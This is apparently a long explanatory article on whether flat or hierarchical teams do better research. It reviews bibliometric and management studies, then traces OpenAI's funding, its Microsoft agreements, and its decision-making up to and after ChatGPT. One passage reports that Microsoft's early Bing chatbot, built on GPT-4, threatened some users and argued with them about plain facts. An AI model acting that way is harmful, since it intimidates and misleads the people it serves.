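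The size of the effects is also hard to judge. *Quantifying Hierarchy in Scientific Teams* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022), a companion paper on methods, reports that adding the L-ratio to the other variables raised the variance explained by 167% for disruption, 121% for short-term citations and 17% for novelty. These must be relative increases. If the other variables explained 1% of the variation in disruption, a 167% increase would bring the total to 2.67%.

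Nobel laureates were also 42.4% more likely than scientists in general to have written their first paper in a flat team, according to the companion paper. This may be because flat teams train people well, or because supervisors give promising students more to do.

### Small teams and large ones

Small teams are usually flatter, so some of the apparent benefit of flatness could come from size. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) studied the effect of size in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. As teams grew from one person to 50, disruption fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Much of the effect remained when the researchers followed the same people between smaller and larger teams.

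Good work can get a low disruption score. In the same study, a 1995 paper from Wolfgang Ketterle's group scored in the bottom 3%, although Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize for the work. The paper reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted 70 years earlier. Later physicists cited the paper together with the theory it confirmed, which lowers the score.

The L-ratio results hold for teams of the same size, so flatness seems to matter separately from size. Xu and colleagues suggest that turning a supporting author into a leader may do more for novelty than changing the number of authors. If that is right, an organisation that has to be large could still produce more novel work by sharing out the leading roles, without firing anyone.

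### When more people conceive the idea

*Do more heads imply better performance?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a narrower definition of leadership. Across 141,550 papers published in PLOS journals between 2007 and 2015, it counted as "thought leaders" only the authors who "conceived and designed the experiments", not those who only wrote or supervised. Teams with a larger share of these leaders were less disruptive.

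They checked this with matched groups of teams. Each match had the same number of authors, field, year and mix of genders, and was similar in the number of references and in the thought leaders' experience. It was also either international on both sides or on neither. The results were:

| Share of thought leaders in the two groups | Teams in each group | Difference in disruption (percentiles) | Difference in citations over five years |
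|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% against 20% or less | 4,186 | −5.1 | +0.9 (not significant at the 5% level) |
| Above 70% against 30% or less | 10,462 | −3.9 | +0.8 |
| Above 50% against 50% or less | 35,063 | −2.4 | +0.5 |

These differences are small. A typical paper moves from about the 50th percentile of disruption to the 45th when nearly everyone on the team, rather than hardly anyone, helps conceive the idea, and it gains less than one citation on an average of 20. Adding the share of thought leaders to the regressions raised the explained variation in disruption from 4.55% to 4.77%, leaving almost all of it unexplained.

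Citations peaked when 70% of a team were thought leaders, meaning people who conceive the research, but the peak is very flat. By the study's equation, a team at 70% gets about 4% more citations than a team at 20%, and only about 1% more than a team at 100%. I think these differences are too small to justify reorganising a lab.

The study also found that each extra author is associated with a drop of about 0.36 percentiles in disruption, holding field, references and the other variables constant. At that rate, 49 extra authors would correspond to a drop of about 18 percentiles, far less than the 70 that Wu, Wang and Evans found.

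### How the definition can reverse the result

Both findings about leadership can be true, as two invented papers with six authors each illustrate. On paper A, one person has the idea, three others help interpret the results and write them up, and two only run experiments. On paper B, three people have the idea together and do all the writing, and the other three run experiments.

| | Authors who conceived the research | Authors who led in any way | Share of thought leaders | L-ratio |
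|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 1 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Paper B | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Paper A is flatter by the L-ratio, and paper B is flatter by the share of thought leaders. If papers like A tend to be more disruptive than papers like B, flatter teams will appear more disruptive when flatness is measured by the L-ratio, but less disruptive when it is measured by the share of thought leaders.

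One plausible explanation for this, which nobody has tested as a whole, has two parts. An odd idea may survive better with one person than in a committee, where people talk each other into something more sensible. Once the idea exists, it may help to have several people argue about what the results mean. Zhao and colleagues suggest something similar to the first part, citing evidence that group members neutralise one another's viewpoints.

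Part of the conflict may also come from how the researchers counted leaders. Anyone who conceived and designed a study is a leader under both definitions, so for the same papers the share of thought leaders cannot exceed the L-ratio. Yet the average share of thought leaders is 0.54, while Xu and colleagues report an average L-ratio of 0.43 for *PLOS ONE*. The two samples only partly overlap, but a gap in that direction is hard to explain unless the two groups also read the contribution statements differently. The obvious next step would be to calculate both measures, and disruption, for one set of papers.

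### Is hierarchy just a side effect of size?

*Not Just Large* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, April 2026) compared teams in the 15 countries that publish most, using 150,817 papers from PLOS journals and *PNAS*. It classed a team as "tall" (hierarchical) if its L-ratio was below 0.5. The share of tall teams was 45.0% in China, 39.7% in South Korea and 36.2% in Japan, compared with 19.9% in the United States.

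East Asian teams are also larger, but their size explains little of the gap. Their L-ratios are 0.197 lower on average and still 0.166 lower after adjusting for team size, so teams of the same size can divide the leading work very differently.

The researchers looked at two other explanations. One is culture, measured by a national index of how far people accept unequal power. The other is funding, since the main funders of basic science in China, Japan and South Korea support more tall teams than their national averages. Culture would predict a gap of 0.128 and funding a gap of 0.151. These add up to 0.279, well over the 0.166 to be explained, so the two must overlap. With only three East Asian countries in the sample, separating the effects of culture and funding would be very hard.

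Liu and colleagues found the same East Asian pattern with the thought-leader definition, but they did not measure how disruptive the papers were. Their warning that tall teams may hold back disruptive research in East Asia is based on the earlier L-ratio findings, and the thought-leader study suggests the opposite.

The two studies also differ on how common hierarchy is. Xu and colleagues estimate that teams with L-ratios below 0.5 rose from 50% of all teams in 1950 to 70% in 2015. Using the same definition, Liu's group finds only about 21% outside the three East Asian countries, and a shift towards flatter teams from 2009 to 2016. Xu's estimate comes mostly from a neural network's predictions for all of science, while Liu's comes from actual statements in a few journals, which probably explains some of the difference. Still, the disagreement is a reason to be wary of any confident claim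 about how hierarchical science has become.

### Computer science and industry

AI labs employ mainly computer scientists and engineers, whereas PLOS journals publish mostly biology and medicine. *Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2022) is more relevant to AI labs because 3.66 million of the 7.7 million teams it covers were in computer science. (The lead author is Huimin Xu, not the Fengli Xu of the L-ratio studies.) The study used career age as a proxy for power, so a team counted as flat if its members had been publishing for similar lengths of time.

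They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same career age and approaches one when a single person has nearly all the experience. Flatter teams generally received more citations, particularly when their members were senior. The pattern also held among the 135,934 computer science teams whose members all came from industry.

However, the relationship is a curve, and perfectly equal teams do not do best. At average seniority, the study's equation gives the most citations over two years at a Gini coefficient of about 0.27, close to the average computer science team's 0.30. Teams with one veteran and many beginners do clearly worse.

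The result also seems to conflict with the L-ratio studies, in which flat teams got fewer citations in the first ten years, but again the definitions differ. A professor and her student can share every leading task on a paper despite being 30 years apart, and two professors of the same age can split the work so that only one leads.

Prominent people can influence research without leading the team. *Don't follow the leader* (Kelty, Baten and colleagues, 2023) identified 303 "superstars" among 292,394 physicists by their citation records. Researchers who often worked with the superstars or cited them published more and received more citations, but their work was no more innovative and was more repetitive. The advantage in publications and citations disappeared when the study excluded papers coauthored with superstars. This is evidence about fame, not management, but a lab with very few managers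 can still have a famous scientist whose taste everyone copies.

### Creative and commercial success

Unlike a team of authors, a company has to make enough money to survive. Lee (2022), in *The myth of the flat start‐up*, studied a large sample of video game start-ups and distinguished creative success (novelty) from commercial success (profitability). Flatter start-ups did better creatively but were more likely to fail commercially.

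His explanation is that a flat structure has too few managers to direct the staff, so they drift into power struggles or explore ideas without finishing them. He concludes that a few levels of management can substantially help a start-up survive, with a potentially small loss of creativity.

In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Lee said that the most successful firms that begin flat usually start adding managers at about 20 or 30 employees. By that standard, OpenAI and its rivals outgrew a flat structure very early. He also said that when nobody is formally in charge, men, who are usually the majority, tend to gain influence and take the most promising projects. This resembles Jo Freeman's argument about informal elites.

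Flatness may affect who applies for a job. In a field experiment with about 8,000 job candidates, Lee and two colleagues found that advertising a flat structure cut women's share of applicants by 25%. The Wharton School's *Saerom (Ronnie) Lee* page lists likely reasons from a follow-up survey, including worries about workload, fit and career progression. Unlike most research on flat firms, this was an experiment, though it tested the advertisement and not the structure itself.

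Jaeho Choi and Lee have also built a computational model of growing start-ups in which the best span of control narrows as a firm grows. A young firm is short of ideas, so it benefits from wide spans that let many through, while a larger firm has plenty of ideas but too little time to deal with them.

*What Makes a Game High-rated?* (Ullmann, Politowski and colleagues, 2021) examined 200 game projects and found no correlation between a game's score and how much freedom its developers had. Larger teams often earned higher scores. Scores don't measure novelty or profit, so this doesn't contradict Lee, but it suggests that freedom is not enough to make a product people like.

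### Having ideas and choosing between them

Lee's trade-off makes more sense if hierarchy affects different stages of the work differently. Keum and See (2017) tested this in *The Influence of Hierarchy on Idea Generation and Selection*, using a field study of a multinational fashion retailer and a laboratory experiment. According to a summary by CU Denver Business School (2018), hierarchy hindered people in generating ideas but helped them in screening those ideas.

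This is some of the stronger evidence on the question because it includes an experiment in which the researchers set the structure themselves. But the participants were choosing ideas in a laboratory, and a fashion retailer learns from customers within a season whether it chose well, while a research lab may wait years to find out.

Deniz and Sørensen (2019) argue in *Organizational vs. Crowd Selection* that people who know what their managers look for will propose less varied ideas. For example, a researcher who has seen the head of research turn down three proposals on robotics probably won't write a fourth. If a lab follows the natural recommendation to let everyone propose and have managers choose, its research may be formally bottom-up, but the managers' tastes can still shape the list of proposals before they read it.

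### What 54 studies of teams found

The broadest evidence comes from Greer, de Jong and colleagues (2018), who combined 54 studies covering 13,914 teams in *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness*. On average, more hierarchical teams performed slightly worse, but the correlation was only −0.08, so hierarchy accounts for less than 1% of the differences in performance. Hierarchy's correlation with team viability, roughly a team's ability to keep working together, was −0.11.

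Conflict explained the harm done by hierarchy. The harm was worse in teams whose membership kept changing, whose members had different skills, or in which people could move up and down the ranking. A fast-growing AI lab has all three conditions. The researchers found no support for the usual argument that hierarchy improves performance by making coordination easier.

Across the 54 studies, hierarchy was no more helpful when tasks were interdependent, which is a problem for a theory from sport. Huimin Xu and colleagues review studies in which unequal pay and playing time went with more wins for professional basketball teams, while unequal pay went with worse results in baseball. One proposed reason is that basketball players depend on each other at every moment, and baseball players much less so. By analogy, a large training run would need hierarchy and separate small experiments would not.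 Across the same 54 studies, hierarchy did help more when tasks were ambiguous, roughly the opposite of what people who favour flat research teams would expect.

These studies mostly compare differences in rank or influence within teams. A team of equals can sit under six layers of management, and we can't judge from the meta-analysis whether those layers are a good idea.

### Google and Valve without managers

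In 2002 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, got rid of engineering managers, hoping to speed up new ideas and recreate the atmosphere of graduate school. According to *How Google Sold Its Engineers on Management* (Garvin, 2013), the experiment lasted only a few months because too many people went straight to Page with expense reports and personal conflicts. In Garicano's terms, Page had become the specialist handling everyone's problems, including the easy ones.

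Fast Company Middle East reports that when engineers had no managers, some projects also couldn't get the resources they needed, others duplicated each other, and the engineers wanted feedback and career advice.

Google later studied whether its managers mattered. Garvin reports that employees with highly rated managers were happier and less likely to leave. That is a good reason to replace bad managers with good ones, but it doesn't show whether having either is better than having no manager.

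Valve, the game company behind *Half-Life* and the online shop Steam, lasted much longer without managers. *Managing Innovation without Managers*, a case study, describes a company of over a hundred people in which nobody had a boss, an official title or a job description. It credits this structure with making Valve's products better, but also finds that a strong social hierarchy developed in place of a formal one. Jeri Ellsworth, a hardware engineer who lost her job there in 2013, said the company had a hidden layer of powerful management, and compared it to high school.

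Valve's own handbook for new employees (2012) listed drawbacks, including that the company was bad at mentoring, spreading information internally and predicting anything more than a few months ahead. Poor long-range prediction would be a serious problem for a lab that must order chips years in advance.

During the 2010s Valve started and abandoned several games. In *The Final Hours of Half-Life: Alyx* (Keighley, 2020), Robin Walker, a long-serving developer, recalls that staff eventually had to admit they were wrong to think people would be happiest working on whatever they liked most. Many of them then joined a single large project, which became *Half-Life: Alyx*. As with the rival Codex prototypes at OpenAI, staff who could choose their own work found it easier to start projects than to get enough people working on one of them.

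Supercell, the Finnish studio that makes *Clash of Clans*, is a more encouraging example. Graft (2018) reports that its creative staff essentially run the company while management stays out of their way, and that Supercell made $810 million in profit on $2 billion in revenue in 2017. Its chief executive, Ilkka Paananen, said that resisting the traditional approach gets harder as a company becomes more successful.

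Famous cases like these are a biased sample. Hardly anyone writes about a flat studio that ran out of money after 18 months, although Lee's results suggest there are many. Valve takes a cut of other companies' sales on Steam, so it could pay for years of unfinished games, much as AT&T's monopoly paid for long-term research at Bell Labs. Valve's success may have allowed its flat structure rather than resulted from it.

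### Applying this to AI labs

A flat team of authors can work inside a hierarchical company. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its eight authors declared that they had contributed equally and listed their names in random order, so by most measures the team was extremely flat. They did the work at Google, which had more than 70,000 employees and many managers. The bibliometric studies are evidence for letting small groups share the leading work on a project, but they are much weaker evidence about how many layers the company around those groups should have.

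When a game start-up wastes a year on a bad idea, the loss falls on its own staff and investors, whereas a wasted training run also leaves a lab's other teams with less compute. By Sah and Stiglitz's reasoning, this difference strengthens the case for letting managers select the largest projects.

Labs don't always want disruptive work. Making the current model cheaper or more reliable is valuable, but would score badly on a measure of disruption. Labs also keep many of their results secret, so citation counts miss them. Flat teams' long-term citation advantage appears after 20 years, and OpenAI is only 11 years old.

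It is hard to tell from any single lab's history whether a flat structure improves its work, because growth tends to bring managers, customers and outside money at about the same time. A lab could learn more by experimenting on itself. For example, it could randomly choose 20 of 40 similar research teams to get their own budget of chips for a year, and have the other 20 apply to a manager for each project. Judges who didn't know which teams were which could then assess the results. Labs run far more expensive experiments every week, but none seems to have published one on its own management.

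## What did people fear Microsoft's money would do to OpenAI's research?

Critics and some insiders feared that products would come to determine what OpenAI researched, that it would keep its research secret instead of publishing it, that it would struggle to keep a dangerous model from Microsoft, and that it would become bureaucratic as it grew. By November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first two fears had partly come true, although both changes had begun before Microsoft invested. Bureaucracy had hardly started by then. A few months later, the fear about keeping a dangerous model from Microsoft looked well founded.

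Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. He contends that OpenAI abandoned its nonprofit mission to enrich its insiders and Microsoft, according to trial coverage by Piedmont Exedra (2026), a Californian news site. The emails in the case are often frank, but Musk's side chose many of them to support his claims.

### How did the early lab choose its projects?

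In a June 2015 email, Altman suggested to Musk that they start with seven to ten people (The Verge, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, 2026). Altman recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that the plan was to put out research papers. OpenAI had no product or business model, and he compares its early years to an academic lab "lost in the wilderness".

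Insiders remember the size of the early lab differently, but its tax returns give a rough check. They list 52 employees for 2016 and 99 for 2017. These figures include everyone employed at any point in the year, so the number at work on a given day was probably lower. In March 2019 OpenAI said it had about 100 staff. Later returns are much less useful. The *Form 990* for 2020 lists only 11 employees, presumably because nearly everyone had moved to the for-profit partnership. Extracts on Siviq show that the nonprofit had contributed assets to that partnership.

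Karen Hao, then a reporter at MIT Technology Review, spent three days at OpenAI's office in August 2019 and published a profile the following February. Dario Amodei, the research director, described the lab's research to her as a portfolio of bets. The language team bet that a system could learn a great deal about the world from text alone, and the robotics team bet that intelligence needs a body. The more successful bets would attract more people, and the teams would eventually merge behind a single technical direction. So before Microsoft's money could have had much effect, OpenAI's leaders already expected to have fewer independent projects over time.

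The first big shared effort was a system to play Dota 2, a five-on-five video game. The system beat some of the world's best human teams. According to TubeGraph's summary of an interview with Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, the project convinced people at the lab that they could solve problems by increasing scale.

Language models then became OpenAI's main work. Its first GPT paper, in 2018, had four authors, and training the model took about one petaflop/s-day (a quadrillion operations per second for a day). The GPT-3 paper, in 2020, had 31 authors, and training the model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A project of that size needs a large part of a lab's people and chips, so someone has to decide which other work the lab will give up.

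The projects OpenAI stopped included robotics and games. McGrew recalls that the lab decided to "double down" on language models, which meant reorganising teams and changing people's jobs, and that stopping the more exploratory projects was painful. He also says that great researchers kept a lot of freedom to pursue fundamental problems. That may be true, but roboticists who wanted to keep building robots had to do so elsewhere.

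### Why did OpenAI want outside money?

OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, and news reports often described this as money the lab already had. Its tax returns show revenue of only about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017, mostly from contributions and grants. Salaries alone were hard to cover with that revenue. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) reports that OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, more than $1.9 million in 2016. That was nearly 15% of the year's revenue. Kahn also points out that corporate labs often belonged to companies with their own cloud businesses, so they didn't have to pay market rates for computing.

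Microsoft was not eager to support OpenAI at first. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and found that Altman negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft in 2016, spread over three years. In 2017 Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers to train the Dota system. Microsoft's cloud executives decided this would cost too much, and OpenAI went to Google instead. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

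The other obvious source of money was Musk, and he wanted far more control than Microsoft later got. In September 2017 he told Brockman and Sutskever that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of a for-profit OpenAI, and one proposed division of the shares gave him 51.2%. They replied that he might gain absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that equals or surpasses people at most tasks. Musk had by then paused his usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and he left the board in February 2018. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, thought OpenAI's most promising option was to attach itself to Tesla and use the carmaker as its "cash cow".

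Philanthropists might have given OpenAI more money. In 2017 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, wrote that Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a large grantmaking organisation, disliked the plan to become a for-profit and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Zilis was only repeating what Altman had told her. It also seems unlikely that any donor would have paid for the computing OpenAI wanted. In December 2018 Musk told Altman that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

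OpenAI's main argument for taking the money was that it could not compete with Google without billions of dollars. Musk, its most prominent critic, had made the same argument. In October 2020 Altman told Musk that Microsoft seemed the best way to get the money "with the least compromise". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman said he still saw no other way that OpenAI could have got where it is. Both men had an obvious interest in saying so. The argument also depends on the premise that OpenAI had to train the largest models itself. A lab that studied only smaller models could have managed with much less money, though it would have had little influence over how other companies built the large ones.

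McGrew describes this period as a series of "refoundings", one every 18 months to two years. OpenAI created a for-profit arm, then took Microsoft as a partner, then began selling its own products. The first two were controversial inside the lab. Each refounding changed the organisation's purpose and the sort of person who belonged there. Someone who joined in 2016 to write papers could be working four years later on one very large model for a company with customers.

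### What did Microsoft get?

In 2019, OpenAI created a partnership that capped investors' profits and gave anything above the cap to the nonprofit. The first investors could make up to 100 times what they put in. Critics called this a ploy to raise expectations, according to *OpenAI Under Fire*, a newsletter summary of Hao's profile. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues that the cap on Microsoft's return was larger than 90% of public companies, so it wasn't very constraining or altruistic.

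Microsoft and OpenAI have revised their agreement several times:

| Date | Money | Microsoft's rights | Limits on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion, with an option for another $1 billion | Exclusive supply of cloud computing; a commercial licence; approval of "Major Decisions" | No licence to AGI; capped profits |
| March 2021 | Microsoft commits up to $2 billion more | Approval rights continue | The AGI exclusion continues |
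| January 2023 | Microsoft invests $10 billion | Continued access to OpenAI's technology, short of AGI | OpenAI's board can declare AGI, which would cut Microsoft off from later models |
| October 2025 | OpenAI commits to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services | About 27% of the company; rights to models and products through 2032, including after AGI | No right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing; an independent panel must confirm any declaration of AGI |
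| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap | A licence through 2032; OpenAI's products ship first on Microsoft's cloud, with some exceptions | The licence is no longer exclusive; OpenAI can sell on any cloud |

The 2025 terms also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's research until 2030 or until the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI (2025) defined research as the confidential methods used to develop its models. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, the payments no longer depend on technical progress, so the agreement no longer needs a definition of AGI. The Decoder reports that the AGI clause is gone.

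In practice, Microsoft could veto changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to its partners, and any merger or dissolution. Such decisions needed approval from partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. It had no formal right to choose research projects, stop a paper or set a release date, so its approval rights were narrower than "captured", the word Musk used in 2020, might suggest. Brockman told Kahn in 2019 that Microsoft could have a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it up. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, later testified that the company had "zero voting rights".

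The veto still gave Microsoft a great deal of bargaining power. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and a funding round led by the investment company SoftBank depended on OpenAI making the change by the end of the year. Microsoft had to approve the change, and the two companies negotiated its approval, its stake and the new terms together.

Microsoft also had authority that was not written into any contract. It supplied nearly all of OpenAI's computing and could choose whether to pay for the next model. During the crisis of November 2023, Nadella and Scott told Altman which candidates they opposed for a new board, although Microsoft had no seat on the board.

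Testimony at the trial left little doubt that Microsoft wanted a return. Nadella said the funding had been commercial from the beginning (Quartz, 2026). Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023, when the target was about seven times the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had invested. In recorded testimony, Wetter said Microsoft had collected roughly $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship. Microsoft now makes more than that in a single quarter, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026), which puts OpenAI's contribution at $10 billion for the quarter ending in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. The two figures may not count exactly the same things.

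Microsoft and OpenAI each thought it might end up too dependent on the other. In April 2022, while preparing to put another $10 billion into OpenAI, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire's report of his testimony. In the 1980s, IBM had let Microsoft, then a small supplier, provide the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry. Nadella also called the OpenAI investment a "one-way door".

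### Would products set the agenda?

Karpathy raised this fear in January 2018, more than a year before the deal. He wrote to Musk that becoming a for-profit could bring in steady revenue, but that building a product from scratch would "steal focus" from research, and investors might push the lab in the wrong directions. The warning was reasonable, though he was by then a Tesla employee arguing for a merger with Tesla. That August, OpenAI sent possible investors a draft of its terms and told them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The draft put OpenAI's mission ahead of any duty to make a profit and left the lab free to spend all of its income on research.

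The deal with Microsoft raised the same worry outside OpenAI. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, told Kahn that anyone who had believed Musk and Altman were building a nonprofit for the good of mankind was fooling themselves. He also wondered why Microsoft needed OpenAI when it already had a very respected research institution. Brockman answered that OpenAI would license some technology to pay for its work on AGI, but would refuse any licence that went against its mission.

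OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Sales were modest, and Altman remembers copywriting as the only use customers could build a real business on. His tone with Microsoft was more commercial than the 2018 terms had been. In February 2021, while negotiating the next investment, he told Microsoft executives that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

The best evidence that commercial pressure reached the staff comes from Mira Murati, then vice president of applied AI and partnerships. She wrote in her notes that the most-cited goal inside OpenAI in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. According to her testimony, Altman told employees that Nadella and Scott considered this necessary to justify the next investment, possibly as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales and marketing staff and its business for corporate customers.

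Murati was relaying what Altman said Microsoft wanted. A chief executive who wants his researchers to care about revenue may find it convenient to say that the investor insists on it. But whether the pressure began with Nadella or with Altman makes little difference to a researcher. The lab has clearly changed since it planned to publish papers, because its most-cited goal is now a revenue target.

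It is less clear that the money changed what OpenAI researched. OpenAI had already published GPT-2 when Microsoft invested, and Nadella testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI largely because they found its work on language models more promising than other approaches. So the research direction partly attracted the money. The money then let OpenAI pursue that direction on a much larger scale, which left less room for other research. OpenAI might well have dropped robotics anyway, since Amodei's portfolio was supposed to narrow. But a language model could earn revenue in 2021 and a robot hand couldn't, and that probably influenced the choice.

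Just before ChatGPT launched, products had become one of OpenAI's main goals, but researchers still had a large say in what to build. OpenAI had not yet had to serve a hundred million users. When Microsoft pressed for something specific, it was about sales. In January 2023, Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT and told him sooner was best.

### Would secrecy replace publication?

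Many researchers first accused OpenAI of secrecy in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but held back the full model, citing possible misuse. Some thought OpenAI was hyping the danger. It released the full model that November. Altman now says he regrets some of the language OpenAI used, but insists the people who made the decision meant well.

Hao's profile made the broader charge that competition and the need for money had eroded OpenAI's original openness. One of her examples was a project to train a model on text, images and other data using an enormous amount of computing power. OpenAI gave the project to a small team, which others would later join, and kept interns out of the company meeting where it was announced. Musk joined the critics in September 2020, after OpenAI licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, calling the move "the opposite of open".

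Musk had agreed to less openness years before, when he answered "Yup" to an email Sutskever sent him and Altman in January 2016, a month after the launch. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He thought sharing everything was right in the short and perhaps medium term because it helped with recruitment.

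Microsoft can't be the original cause of the secrecy, because Sutskever's email came more than three years before the investment and OpenAI withheld GPT-2 five months before it. But selling models gave OpenAI another reason to keep them private, since a lab has trouble charging for a model that anyone can download.

By late 2022, the results were mixed. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a long paper but never released the model, so outsiders could use it only through OpenAI or Microsoft. It continued to publish a good deal of other research and gave away some smaller models, including one that transcribes speech. Outside researchers could still learn roughly how OpenAI's older models worked, but the public knew nothing about its best model, GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022.

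### Could OpenAI keep a model from Microsoft?

The founders had wanted their board to control dangerous releases, and in November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring its consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Giving an outside partner a right to the lab's models would leave an obvious gap in such a rule.

Brockman promised in 2019 that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license a given technology, which seemed to leave it free to withhold one. But by 2020 Microsoft had its own copy of GPT-3 to use in its products. Altman presented this to Musk as a good deal because OpenAI could still offer the model to everyone else, but that did not protect OpenAI's freedom to hold a model back.

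The safety version of this fear appears most clearly in *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a 2023 forum post. The post argued that OpenAI seemed to have to share every model short of AGI, and defined AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A model could fall well short of that and still help someone cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's caution about deployment would then matter little, because Microsoft could deploy the same model less carefully. The post acknowledged that the terms were opaque and that Microsoft probably did not have full real-time access to OpenAI's models.

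GPT-4's release soon tested these fears. Brockman says OpenAI waited six months after finishing the model before releasing it in March 2023. Microsoft had already released a new version of its Bing search engine in February with a chatbot, which Altman has confirmed was GPT-4's first launch. The chatbot threatened some users and argued with others about plain facts. A commenter on the forum post noted that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against launching so early, and suspected that Microsoft had fine-tuned an earlier, less polished version of GPT-4 without OpenAI's help.

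OpenAI had decided to keep working on the model, but Microsoft released a version of it to the public in the Bing chatbot. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review such releases, although little is public about how it worked. Nobody came to serious harm from the chatbot, but the release showed that just before ChatGPT launched, OpenAI could delay its own products and had much less power over Microsoft's.

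### Why did the founders of Anthropic leave?

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. The next year he founded Anthropic with several colleagues, including Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who had led a study of how language models improve with scale. OpenAI thus lost some of the people most responsible for the direction it had just committed to.

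The usual explanation is that the group that left OpenAI objected to Microsoft. In 2021 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the split, reported that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after the 2019 investment. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, Amodei said it was false that the group left because of the Microsoft deal or because it disliked commercial products. After all, its members had built GPT-3 and helped to commercialise it. By his account, they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to build and commercialise models safely, and found it more productive to start their own company than to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

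Anthropic's later history fits his account fairly well. It took billions of dollars from Amazon and Google and sells its models to businesses, so its founders can't have objected to large investors in principle. But Amodei also acknowledged that people at OpenAI had argued a lot about exactly how to do the Microsoft deal. The two accounts are closer than they first appear, because the dispute was apparently over whether to trust OpenAI's leaders to resist Microsoft afterwards, rather than whether to take a large company's money.

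The split also shows how researchers can influence a lab without the formal right to decide. Amodei ran much of OpenAI's research and still could not settle its overall direction, but he could leave and take a good part of the team with him. This limits a lab's leaders, who can't easily replace such people. But it is a rather blunt check, because once the dissenters had gone, OpenAI had fewer senior people who might object the next time.

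### Would growth bring bureaucracy?

Altman worried about OpenAI's size and wrote a memo in 2020 about staying small. Musk had earlier made nearly the opposite complaint. In December 2016, when the lab had about 50 people and no investors, he wrote that making it a nonprofit might have been a mistake because the "sense of urgency is not as high".

Of these fears, this one had come true least by the end of 2022. In January 2023, Altman said OpenAI had 375 employees, a little under four times as many as when Microsoft first invested. A lab of that size can still run with a single layer of managers if each one supervises many people.

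OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT with very little procedure. It had planned to release a chatbot with GPT-4, and its staff were so used to that model that they no longer thought much of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Altman wanted to release the chat interface with the older model first, so that the public would not encounter the interface and GPT-4 at the same time. Most people at the company thought it wouldn't be very good. "Finally I just said, 'Let's do it,'" he recalls, and they chose the name within about a day of the launch.

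That decision was hierarchical, since the chief executive overruled most of the people who had an opinion, but it involved little bureaucracy. In 2022, OpenAI could still act on one person's hunch before the holidays. Altman says the company built most of its corporate organization in the six months after ChatGPT came out.

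## How did decision-making at OpenAI change after ChatGPT?

After ChatGPT came out, fewer people at OpenAI could settle important questions. This was a bigger change than the growth in layers of management, which was probably small. In mid-2025, two and a half years after the release, small groups could still start projects without asking permission, but executives were increasingly deciding which of those projects to merge, staff or drop. By August 2026, one of those executives, Greg Brockman, was in charge of nearly all of the company's products.

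### The hiring limit that failed

Altman, whose 2020 memo was about staying small, tried to limit hiring after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI had roughly 300 staff at the time. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Altman wanted to hire about 100 more, other executives wanted 500 or more, and they settled on 250 to 300.

OpenAI exceeded the limit. By the summer of 2023, according to Hao, as many as 30 or even 50 people were joining each week, including recruiters brought in to speed up hiring further. One recruiter complained that the pressure was forcing his team to accept weaker candidates. Firings also rose, and staff often learned that a colleague had gone only when they noticed a deactivated Slack account.

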